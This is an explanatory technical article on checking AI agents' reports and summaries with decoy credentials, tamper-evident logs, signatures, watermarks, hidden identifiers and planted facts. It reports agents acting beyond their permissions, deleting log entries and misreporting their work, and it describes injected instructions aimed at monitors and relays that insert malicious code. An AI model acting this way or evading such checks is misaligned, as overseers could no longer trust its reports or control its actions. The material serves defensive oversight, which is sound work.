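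A link on the public web attracts far more visitors. Seiden and colleagues set up 20 invented sites, and each had between 313 and 674 distinct visitors over the study, most of them scrapers and other bots. The researchers had submitted the sites to search engines and linked to them from their own pages, so a link in a private log would draw much less traffic. But if the agent copied the link into a page that the company then published, outside crawlers would soon find it.

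The name in the alert is weak evidence of what triggered it, since six of the 18 chatbots used crawlers that looked like ordinary browsers. The time and network address are more useful, but an indexer on the log server has the same address as the agent. Putting a separate link for each run in a folder that only the agent can read removes most of this ambiguity.

Decoy keys cause fewer stray alerts, because a program has to try to log in with one to trigger an alert. But a security scanner that looks for leaked keys and tests whether they work would also set off the decoy. The user's own agent can trigger an alert without doing anything wrong, too. Zeltser suggests adding a decoy to the list of outside tools that an agent can connect to, but warns that the user must switch off automatic connection for that entry, because otherwise the agent would trigger the alert just by starting up.

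### Records that the agent doesn't write

A decoy covers one action, so the engineer also needs a fuller record that the agent can't edit. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA recommended both decoys and such records in a joint list of ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable AI agents. The list is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate these agents.

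The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports a suggestion to place canaries in an agent's environment to detect access beyond the intended limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists other measures that bear on an agent's reports. It says operators should keep agents away from the monitoring systems and their logs, and should retain time-stamped, tamper-resistant records for reconstructing what an agent did, including its tool calls (the individual commands it sent to software). After an incident, it says, people should verify the key facts and models from a different family should cross-check them.

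The decoy key could not reveal the deletion of entry 137, but a complete record of tool calls would. The key is still useful for checking whether the record is complete. If the alert log shows that the key was used at 14:31 and the record has no tool call at that time, the agent acted in a way the record doesn't cover, and the engineer should stop treating the record as complete.

The agencies also advise operators to assume that an agent's output may contain attacks on the monitor. If the engineer asked a second model to compare the report with the alert log, the report could include an instruction to find no discrepancies. The engineer can avoid this risk by using an ordinary program to list each use of the key beside the report's credentials section.

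According to National Law Review, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which the agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If a hidden instruction in the log led the agent to try the key, the event would fall outside this definition, although the alert would look the same. The engineer would need the log entries and the tool-call record to tell the two cases apart.

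In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticised the NIST document for neglecting organisations that merely use agents or suffer from their actions. He pointed out that its list of places to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. Those systems keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write, and he advised companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence. His company works in this field, but following the advice doesn't require buying anything, because the engineer can already compare the report with the log server's record of logins.

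CISA had taken a similar position in an August 2026 logging guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the guide treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. CISA was discussing tools that analyse logs, but an agent's report on its own work deserves no higher status. CISA also warned that summarised logs can lack details an analyst needs, so the engineer should keep the 200 original entries after the page is finished.

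She should also keep the alert log long enough to cover actions that are discovered late. The Mitiga executive listed several cases from 2026 in which agents' unauthorised actions took months to be discovered. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies. Many organisations delete such logs after 90 days. The federal baseline in CISA's guide, which is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, would have covered all three cases.

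## What do hashes and signatures prove about a text, and what can they not prove?

The logs that the engineer keeps for six months are good evidence only if nobody edits them. Stored hashes can show her whether anyone has changed the logs or the page that went to the head of operations.

### One changed word

A reader can compute this toy hash by hand. It numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and counts a space as 0. The running total starts at zero. For each character in the sentence, the hash multiplies the total by 31, adds the character's number, and keeps only the last four digits. The word "One" gives 15, then 15 × 31 + 14 = 479, then 479 × 31 + 5 = 14,854, which shortens to 4854. The table gives the final values for two versions of a sentence on the page.

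| Sentence | Toy hash |
|---|---|
| One backup failed | 2545 |
| No backup failed | 8540 |

If the engineer stored the hash 2545 when the model finished, and the sentence on the page now hashes to 8540, the sentence has changed. The new hash doesn't show which word changed or what the sentence used to be.

The toy hash has only 10,000 possible values, so a tamperer could try different wordings until one happened to give 2545. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody has published two texts with the same hash. Capitals, punctuation and spaces also affect the hash, so a program that moves a line break will change it, just as deliberate tampering would.

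### When the tamperer can replace the hash too

Someone who can edit the page can often edit the file that holds its hash. They can change "One" to "No", compute the new hash, 8540, and save it over the old one, 2545, and the check will pass. Because anyone can compute a hash, a hash on its own protects the page only if the engineer keeps it where the tamperer can't change it.

A keyed hash removes this weakness, because the tamperer can't compute the right value for the altered sentence without the key. Juels and Kaliski's customer used one to check an archive. But the head of operations needs the same key to check the page, so a valid value doesn't show which of the two key holders produced it. A keyed hash therefore protects them both against an intermediary but can't settle a dispute between them.

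A digital signature can settle that dispute, because the engineer signs with a private key and everyone else checks with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact text. If the agent on the log server can read the key, it can alter the page and sign the new version, so the engineer should keep the key on a different machine. A signature also does not expire, so an intermediary could send May's page again in June, and the head of operations would notice only if the signed text included the month.

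To prove the date, the engineer sends the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together without seeing the page. If she does this for the log on 1 June and somebody deletes entry 137 on 3 June, he can't get a stamp for the shortened log dated before 3 June. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance*, from a coalition that sets a standard for recording where digital content comes from, describes such a stamp as "proof of existence" at a given time. The stamp doesn't prove that the text was true or that it was the only version. The engineer could get two different pages stamped on the same day and later produce whichever suited her.

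### Chaining eight log entries

A hash chain lets an engineer add a line to a log without hashing the whole log again, because each new value is computed from only the previous value and the new entry. For entries 133 to 140, the program hashes entry 133, then hashes the result together with entry 134, then hashes that result together with entry 135, and so on. The eighth value depends on all eight entries and on their order.

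If somebody deletes entry 137, the program combines entry 138 with the value for 136, which changes the value for 138 and the two after it. Swapping entries 135 and 136 changes every value from 135 on. If the engineer has kept all eight values, she can find where the changes begin by looking for the first mismatch.

A tamperer with full access to the log server can delete the entry and recompute every later value, which leaves a valid chain of seven entries. He can also cut off the last two entries without recomputing anything. The engineer can detect either change only if she has stored the eighth value somewhere else, or had it signed or timestamped. How often she does this matters, because if she saves one value after entry 136 and the next after entry 140, changing or deleting entry 137 between the two saves leaves no mismatch.

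### Showing one entry without the others

An auditor may want to know whether the failed backup was in the log, but the company may not want to show him the other entries. With a chain, he would have to recompute every step from entry 137 onwards, so he would need the later entries too. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until only one value, the root, remains.

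```
                    root
             /                \
            P                  Q
         /     \            /     \
        A       B          C       D
       / \     / \        / \     / \
     133 134 135 136    137 138 139 140
```

The auditor holds only the root, which the company gave him earlier. The engineer sends him entry 137, the hash of entry 138, and the values D and P. He hashes entry 137 and combines the result with the hash of entry 138 to get C. He then combines C with D to get Q, and P with Q to get a root. If this root matches the one he holds, entry 137 was in the log in exactly this form and position. The check takes three extra values for a log of eight entries, eight for 200 entries, and 20 for a million.

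He has the hash of entry 138 but hasn't read the entry. If the entry is only "backup succeeded", he can guess that phrase, hash it, and see whether the two hashes match. To prevent such guessing, the program can add a random number to each entry before hashing it.

The tree also shows whether entries have only been added to a log. When the log had four entries, its root was P. Anyone who saved P can ask for Q, combine the two, and check that the result matches the new root, which shows that the first four entries haven't changed. Transparency logs work this way, and their operators publish signed roots. Web browsers already rely on these logs for the certificates that identify websites. An operator could still show different roots to different people, so people have to compare the roots they receive.

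A hash chain or hash tree protects only the entries added to it. If the monitoring program was switched off when the backup failed, or the agent wrote the log itself and left the failure out, the remaining entries still link correctly. A gap in the numbering would reveal the omission only if a program outside the agent's control assigns the numbers. Otherwise the engineer needs a separate record of the failure, such as an alert from a canary credential or the backup system's own log.

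### An intact summary can still be wrong

Suppose the engineer has hashed the log and the page, signed both hashes and had them timestamped, and everything matches. She knows that the log is the one she stored and that the page is the one the model produced from it, provided her program recorded both at the right moment. The page can still omit entry 137 or falsely state that no backup failed, because the hashes are calculated from the characters, not from what the sentences mean.

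She can get closer by linking each sentence on the page to the entries it is based on. "One backup failed" would include the number and hash of entry 137, so the head of operations could open that entry and know that nobody had rewritten it to fit the page. He would still have to read it, because the hash would match even if the sentence misdescribed the entry. The links would not reveal an omitted outage, because the page has no sentence about it. "No backup failed" depends on all 200 entries, so citing any one of them proves little.

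For a spot check, the engineer draws ten of the 30 real outages at random from the stored original and looks for them on the page. If the page omits six of the 30, she has about a 93 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the six. If it omits only entry 137, she has a one in three chance of finding out, whereas her planted outages would never reveal it. But she first has to know which entries describe outages. If she draws ten from all 190 real entries instead, her chance of picking entry 137 falls to about 5 per cent. She should store the hash of the page before she draws the sample, so that nobody can repair just the entries she is about to check.

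She could also have a different model summarise the log and compare the two pages outage by outage. If each model independently leaves out a given outage 20 per cent of the time, both omit it only 4 per cent of the time. Exactly one omits it 32 per cent of the time, so with 30 outages a month she would have nine or ten disagreements to look up in the log. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because both models may skip a badly worded entry, and a hidden instruction that takes over one may take over the other. Both pages would then be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

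### Relays that can rewrite the page

All of this assumes that the engineer's program hashes what the model wrote. Many programs reach the model through a relay (also called a router), a service that sells access to several companies' models through one connection, often at a discount or in countries where a model isn't on sale. The connections from the engineer to the relay and from the relay to the provider are both encrypted, but the relay decrypts the text in between and can change it. If it changes "One backup failed" to "No backup failed", her program will hash the false version on arrival, and later checks of that version will pass.

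Altered output can do more harm than a false sentence when an agent acts on it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent carries out whatever tool calls it receives, so a coding agent runs an altered command with the developer's authority.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found relays that do this. They bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free relays, about 2 per cent of the total, inserted malicious code into responses. Two used triggers to evade detection, so a few clean responses in testing would not have shown that they were safe. Seventeen relays touched canary credentials for Amazon's cloud that the researchers had planted. One relay emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had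 deliberately exposed.

A later study found no such code. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent harmless requests for code and installation instructions, screened 3,332 responses in two rounds, and found no confirmed case of injected content. If the responses were independent, the true rate of injection in this kind of traffic would be below 0.09 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

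The samples probably explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues required a credit card or PayPal, an English website and public prices, which excluded most of the sellers Liu and colleagues examined. They also sent isolated requests, with no passwords to steal and no long agent session in which a conditional attack might start. Neither group drew a random sample, so the engineer can't infer her own relay's risk from either result.

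Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. They asked each relay 25 questions per model, five times each, using questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. One relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41 per cent correctly, compared with 100 per cent for Anthropic's own service. The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag.

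The test can't prove whether the relay swapped the model. Added instructions can also lower accuracy and trigger a flag. In simulations where OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers in place of Astra, the test raised a flag only 4 per cent of the time.

Two findings are more directly relevant to summaries. First, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and none of the four returned any in the second round. Second, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. In one case the official count was 36 and the relay's was 4,416. The relay may have added a long instruction before the user's text, which could change what a summary includes, or it may only have reported a higher number. The user can't tell which. Wu and colleagues could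 check the account balance at only one relay, which had charged the user for the extra tokens.

### What model providers sign

A signature from the provider would let the engineer detect a relay's changes. Some providers do sign part of a model's output, but for use when the user's program sends it back to them. Their services don't store the conversation between requests, so the program sends the history each time, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation describes a signature on each block of reasoning. When a block comes back, Anthropic's service verifies the signature to confirm that Claude generated the block. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon, the signature field also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes an encrypted record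 of Gemini's reasoning that the program has to return, with stricter checks for Gemini 3 models than for earlier ones.

Few users notice these signatures. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer describes coming across one in an error message while setting up an OpenClaw agent, and wondering why anyone would sign a model's reasoning.

In practice, the signature stops a user or a relay from feeding the model reasoning that it never produced. It covers the reasoning block but not the answer, so the engineer's page is unprotected. Liu and colleagues wrote that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between its model and the customer. They tested three defences that a customer can install alone, including an append-only log. Such a log can preserve what the relay delivered for a later investigation, but it doesn't record what the model wrote.

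*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes signing responses at the gateway. In simplified form, the signed value is

b = ⟨s, t, H(request), H(tool calls and finish reason)⟩,

where H is a hash, s identifies the session and t is the turn within it. Including s and t prevents a relay from replaying an old response, and including the request prevents it from attaching a genuine answer to a different question. Honest relays rearrange fields and spacing, so the program first reduces each message to a standard form that such changes don't affect.

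That standard form keeps the tool calls and leaves out the prose. This suits an agent that deletes files or installs software, because the damage comes from its commands. But the scheme is useless for a summary, since a relay could rewrite every sentence of the page and the signature would still be valid. The design can include text if an agent executes code written in it, so extending it to summaries seems possible, but it would then raise a false alarm whenever a relay reformatted a paragraph.

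*AEX* (2026) is a better fit for text. A model usually sends its answer in pieces as it writes, and this proposal is meant to detect whether anyone has inserted, deleted, reordered or cut off any of them. Intermediaries that the user trusts may rewrite the output, but each must add its change to a signed record. The head of operations could then see that a translation service had changed the page, and compare the new version with the signed original.

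*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes an alternative that doesn't need the provider's help. The relay would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and the customer could verify which program is running there before sending any text. This would protect the page as it passes through the relay, but the customer would have to trust the maker of the processor.

Wu and colleagues caution that a signature on a token count doesn't show that the count is correct. The same limit applies to every such scheme, so a signature on a summary doesn't show that the model read the log carefully.

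### Signed records inside plain text

Once the page leaves the engineer's systems, people will paste it into emails and chats, and a signature in a separate file will soon get lost. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification attaches a manifest to the content itself. The manifest is a set of statements about the content, such as which program made it, together with a digital signature. Plain text consists only of its characters, so it has no separate space for a manifest as photo and video files do.

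C2PA writes the manifest for plain text in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which normally tell software which form of the preceding character to display. As Constable and Hadley explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026), the scheme uses one selector for each possible value of a byte, so any data can become a run of invisible characters that stays with the text when somebody copies it. The manifest includes a hash of the visible text, which lets the recipient detect an edit. The hash must exclude the invisible characters, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the text being hashed.

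The specification treats this method as a last resort, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a software library that implements it. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* also supports two visible alternatives: a block in a comment or file header, and a tag in a web page. C2PA also allows storing the manifest in a separate repository, which would suit the engineer, who can tell the head of operations where to look.

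Constable and Hadley object that the invisible method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, although they concede that the relevant section doesn't explicitly mention conformance. They made no formal recommendation in their discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode. They suspect that the European Union's AI Act is one reason for the scheme, because it requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. They think the rule makes sense for formats such as PDF and web pages but not for plain text, though regulators may disagree.

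A manifest embedded in text as invisible characters is easy to remove. Anyone can delete the characters, or retype the page with "No" in place of "One", and the result is ordinary text without a manifest. Because nearly all text lacks a manifest, the recipient has no reason to be suspicious unless they know that every genuine page carries one.

### Watermarks that break when somebody edits the text

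A watermark marks a text through its choice of words. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which next words the model should slightly favour. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If half of all possible words are favoured at each step, 300 words of ordinary text will contain about 150 favoured words, while a watermarked text of the same length might contain 200.

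A watermark designed to survive editing is unsuitable for detecting changes to a text. Developers have mostly pursued such watermarks so that a student can't remove one by changing a few words. If the favoured words depend only on the word before, changing "One" to "No" affects two positions, and the count of favoured words falls to 198 at worst. The detector still attributes the whole page, including the false sentence, to the model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this piggyback spoofing.

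A watermark breaks more easily if each word choice depends on a longer stretch of preceding text. If this window is 20 words long, replacing one word disturbs 21 positions in a row. Feng and colleagues give the text two watermarks with separate keys and different windows, one meant to survive edits and the other to break. Their method labels the text "Intact" if it finds both watermarks, "Tampered" if it finds only the sturdier one, and "No-Watermark" if it finds neither. In their tests on two models and two sets of prompts, it detected tampering more often than the methods they compared it with.

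Other designs are also meant to locate the edit. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) uses a pattern in the wording to look for changes. *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into blocks with marked boundaries and checks each one with an error-correcting code. With a mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, it detected about 99.7 per cent of edited blocks, with a false alarm rate of at most 7.6 per cent. If that rate applies to each block independently, a page of ten untouched blocks would have up to a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, whereas a stored hash would raise none on the same page.

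No single watermark in the wording can both survive paraphrase and detect edits. A paraphrase may change most of the words and keep the meaning, while replacing "One" with "No" changes a single word and reverses the meaning. A watermark that survives the paraphrase will also survive the one-word edit. To accept the paraphrase but flag the edit, a detector would have to judge what the sentences mean, which hashes can't do either. Two watermarks together can show that a page started as the model's work and that somebody edited it, but not whether the edit was harmless.

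The engineer may not be able to add these watermarks herself. They alter how the model picks its words, so whoever runs the model has to add them, and she may be using a model that someone else runs.

### Identifiers hidden in documents

A document's owner can hide a signed identifier in the document without running the model that will read it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding such identifiers in selected files to catch people and malware that send confidential files to an AI service. The service has to cooperate by checking for the identifiers before the model reads the text. In a trial with simulated ransomware that relied on a language model, this check blocked the attack before it encrypted any files.

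The identifier is either a keyed hash or a digital signature. Raz and colleagues hid it in four ways: replacing ordinary spaces with lookalikes, inserting zero-width characters, swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and having the small model GPT-2 write a document whose word choices encode it. The table shows the percentage of 100 documents from which they could still recover it.

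| What happened to the text | Spaces | Zero-width characters | Cyrillic letters | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting, or new line breaks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unicode normalisation | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collapsing runs of spaces | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripping invisible format characters | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replacing lookalike letters | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
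| Removing everything but basic ASCII characters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only some of the methods survive ordinary clean-up, although the paper's abstract states that all do. Altered spaces and zero-width characters each failed when used alone and put through normalisation, space-collapsing and format-stripping in sequence. Combinations did better, because the service needs only one surviving copy. Zero-width characters, Cyrillic letters and word choice together survived in 99 per cent of documents after that sequence, and in 97 per cent after deliberate attempts to strip hidden characters. Adding altered spaces as a fourth layer reduced survival in the second test to zero, because removing them also damaged the text that the word-choice decoder had to read.

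There were no false matches in 800 attempts to decode unmarked text. A verified identifier shows that a text came from a certain file, but not that the text is unchanged. The keyed hash or signature covers only the file's identifying number, so someone who leaves the hidden characters in place can rewrite the visible words around them and the identifier will still verify.

The identifier also does not pass from a document to its summary. No identifier survived paraphrasing, and a summary changes at least as much of the wording. The engineer could hide an identifier in the log to learn whether somebody had sent the log to an outside AI service that checks for such identifiers. To mark the page, she would have to add a new identifier after the model had finished writing.

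## How often do these checks raise a false alarm?

A random forbidden marker almost never appears by accident. Conferences that plant ordinary phrases need family-wise error control to keep accidental matches rare. Indexers and scanners cause most false alarms from canary credentials. Required markers are often missing from honestly produced pages, so the engineer has to know how often her summariser normally omits them before she can interpret a missing one.

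### How much honest summaries leave out

One of the largest hand-checked measurements of omissions comes from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes on 25 mock consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Doctors checked the transcripts sentence by sentence and marked every clinically relevant sentence that the note left out. They marked 1,712 of 49,590 sentences (3.45 per cent), or just under four per note, about the same as an earlier study had counted in notes written by people. One omission in six could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

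The 3.45 per cent is lower than the ordinary omission rate that the engineer needs, because it is a share of all sentences in the transcript, including greetings. If only a third of the sentences were relevant, the rate among those would be about 10 per cent.

The instructions also made a large difference. With the same model and the same 25 consultations, one series of rewritten prompts reduced serious omissions from 61 to none. But serious omissions rose from 24 to 47 when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Listing the facts first had helped Fox and colleagues' model check a note, so a step that improves checking can make writing worse. The engineer should measure the rate again whenever she changes the model or the prompt.

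In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to summarise 1,800 conversations, with no further instructions, and counted only key facts. GPT-5 kept 81.7 per cent of them, and the other models kept between 42 and 74 per cent. Most models found long conversations with many speakers harder. GPT-4o kept 80 per cent of the key facts from customer service conversations but only 37 per cent from meetings.

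Newer models may keep more of the facts. The instruction also didn't define what to cover, so some of the omissions reflect disagreement about what matters. The researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60) when they judged which of the doubtful facts were key. Specifying what the summary must cover should lower the rate, but an engineer who asks only for "a summary" should expect it to omit far more than one planted item in twenty.

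Heavier compression loses more information. In an experiment in *Facts as First Class Objects*, Claude condensed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and could then answer only 8 of 20 questions about them. Repeated compression adds to the loss. The agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* had three rules to keep, and on average about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If the engineer's monthly page condenses four weekly pages, each plant has to survive two rounds of summarising, and a 5 per cent loss in each round adds up to nearly 10 per cent.

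An older study shows that losses can bunch together. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read one or more of 26 new works of fiction to judge 130 summaries of them by five models. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries lacked key events. These are shares of summaries with at least one such gap, so they can't be compared with a rate per fact. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. A summariser that does this would tend to lose several items planted early in the text at once.

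### Caveats are easier to lose than facts

A summary can keep a finding but drop the words that limit it, for example by turning "the drug helped most patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in ten models' 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of summaries, while the Claude models did so in at most 20 per cent. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles.

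ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 45 per cent of medical abstracts when asked for a plain summary and in 60 per cent when told to avoid inaccuracies. These figures overstate how often a reader would be seriously misled, because even a change from the past to the present tense counts as broadening.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested something closer to a planted fact. They collected 9,184 statements from clinical documents in which a diagnosis comes with wording that shows how certain it is, such as "no evidence of" or "possible". Three models then wrote handover summaries for other clinicians. The summaries mentioned only 50 to 55 per cent of the diagnoses and gave the original degree of certainty for fewer than half of those, so less than a quarter of the statements came through intact. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but even the best summaries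 mentioned only 68 per cent of the diagnoses and gave the right certainty for 63 per cent of those. The program that searched for each diagnosis recognised only close variants of its name, so it probably counted some paraphrases as omissions.

The style of a caveat may also affect whether a summary keeps it. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, shortening the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges and leave the more formal ones. A caveat can also be lost before summarising starts, because a summariser that receives only the abstract can't keep a caveat that appears only later in the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model tended to rate a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion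 section.

The engineer should therefore write her plants as plain statements ("db-14 was down from 02:10 to 03:45"). If she planted ten *suspected* outages and required the page to mark each one as suspected, an honest page might fail on half of them. To test whether her summariser preserves doubt, she needs a separate set of plants with its own ordinary omission rate.

### How many losses should set off the alarm

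Suppose the engineer has measured an ordinary omission rate of 5 per cent. If losses are independent, the chance that an honest page loses exactly j of its k plants is

C(k, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(k − j),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j plants out of k. With ten plants, an honest page keeps them all 59.9 per cent of the time, loses one 31.5 per cent of the time and loses two 7.5 per cent of the time. That leaves about 1.2 per cent for three or more.

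Suppose a tamperer removes 20 per cent of the outages that the summariser kept. Each plant then survives with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The table shows the results for different alarm thresholds. The last column assumes tampering in 50 of 10,000 summaries.

| Plants | Losses that trigger the alarm | Honest summaries flagged | Tampered summaries caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
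| 10 | 1 or more | 40% | 94% | 1% |
| 10 | 2 or more | 8.6% | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 3 or more | 1.2% | 44% | 16% |
| 50 | 7 or more | 1.2% | 97% | 29% |

The earlier estimate that ten plants catch such a tamperer 89 per cent of the time assumed that honest pages lose nothing. Once she allows for ordinary omissions and wants few false alarms, ten plants miss more than half of the tampering. Fifty plants do much better but are too many for one month's log, so she could plant ten a month and add up the losses over five months. This gives the same odds as fifty plants if the tampering continues throughout, but she has to wait five months.

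The thresholds work only if the assumed rate of ordinary omissions is correct. The next table shows how often the same two alarms would flag an honest summary at other rates.

| Ordinary omission rate | 10 plants, alarm at 3 | 50 plants, alarm at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 90% |

Zhou and colleagues measured a rate of roughly 20 per cent for GPT-5 without a coverage rule. At a rate of 20 per cent, the alarm with fifty plants would go off for nine in ten honest summaries. Adding plants makes the test more sensitive to tampering, but also to an error in the assumed rate.

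To measure how often the summariser loses a plant, the engineer can run it on planted logs on a machine that nobody else can reach. If it loses ten of 200 plants over 20 runs with ten plants each, her estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. The false alarm rate with ten plants could then be from about 0.1 to 5 per cent.

The false alarm rate also rises when losses are concentrated in a few pages. Suppose nine in ten honest pages keep every plant, and the tenth drops each plant with a probability of one half, perhaps because the model ran short of space. The average omission rate is still 5 per cent, but about 9.5 per cent of honest pages lose three or more plants, eight times as many as before. The engineer should therefore record the number of plants lost in each trial run as well as the total.

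### Why most alarms would be false

When tampering is rare, even a test that flags only 1.2 per cent of honest summaries raises mostly false alarms. Of the 10,000 summaries, 9,950 are honest and 50 are tampered with. With ten plants, the test flags about 114 of the honest summaries and 22 of the tampered ones, so 16 per cent of its roughly 137 alarms are true. With fifty plants, it raises about 117 false alarms and 49 true ones, so 29 per cent are true.

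The alarm is still informative. With ten plants, it raises the chance that somebody tampered with a given summary from 0.5 per cent to 16 per cent. That justifies spending an hour with the original log, but not accusing a colleague. The engineer checks only one page a month, so at a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent she would get a false alarm about every seven years. If she set the alarm to go off at a single loss, she would get one every two or three months and would probably soon ignore them.

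After an alarm, she should compare the page with the log and count the missing outages. One missing outage doesn't point to tampering, because with a 5 per cent omission rate, 79 per cent of honest pages are missing at least one of the 30 real outages. An honest page should be missing one or two, and a page from this tamperer about seven. Even if the alarm was false, the comparison lets her add any outages that the model left out, though many of these may be minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that, across 100 emergency department cases, the models left out some clinically relevant information, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

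A model that is simply asked what is missing may also raise many false alarms. When Fox and colleagues submitted possible errors in clinical notes to a verification panel, the panel confirmed only 6.1 per cent of the suspected omissions, compared with 32.2 per cent of the suspected wrong doses.

### Plants that are present but look absent

A paraphrase can also cause a false alarm if the engineer searches only for machine names. A model that matches by meaning does better. Zhou and colleagues tested one against human judgements and got an F1 score of 0.958, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But if the model misses 3 per cent of the plants that are on the page, the apparent omission rate rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent, and with ten plants the share of honest pages flagged rises from 1.2 to 3.8 per cent. The engineer can avoid most of this increase by rereading the page for each plant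 the model marks as missing, and there will rarely be more than one or two.

The summariser may also suspect that a plant is fake. If it includes db-14 with a note that the machine isn't on the equipment list and the entry may be a mistake, the plant counts as kept. If it silently drops the entry instead, the engineer records a loss even though the model's judgement was sound. All ten plants describe machines that don't exist, so a model that suspects one may drop them all.

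A check for a forbidden marker raises a false alarm when the model quotes the planted order, marker included, to warn the reader about it. The engineer can reduce these false alarms by counting the marker only when it stands alone on the last line, where the planted order requires it. She should still read each match, as ICML's organisers did.

### Hidden text that a screen reader reads aloud

Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people, generally ignore the colour of text, so they may read out an instruction hidden in a paper in white on a white page. Converting the file can also expose the instruction, as it did for Sören Auer at NeurIPS.

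A blind reviewer whose screen reader reads out "include the following two phrases in your review" may take it for a request from the conference and comply. The review would then contain both phrases even though no model wrote any of it. Drawing the phrases at random from a long list doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer used them on purpose. Checking the phrases in context doesn't help much either, since they would look the same in a machine-written review. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens. But the risk falls mainly on disabled reviewers, so a conference should ask a flagged reviewer whether they use a screen reader before imposing a penalty.

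Some of the methods for hiding identifiers in documents may cause similar trouble. A screen reader can garble a word that has a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. The engineer's planted outages don't cause these problems because they are ordinary visible text.

### Invented facts left in medical and legal records

A false alarm takes some of the engineer's time, but an invented fact that stays in a patient's record can injure the patient. False sentences were rarer than omissions in the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, but doctors judged that 44 per cent of the false sentences could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. A planted fact is a false sentence added on purpose, and it has to be serious enough that a faithful summary would mention it.

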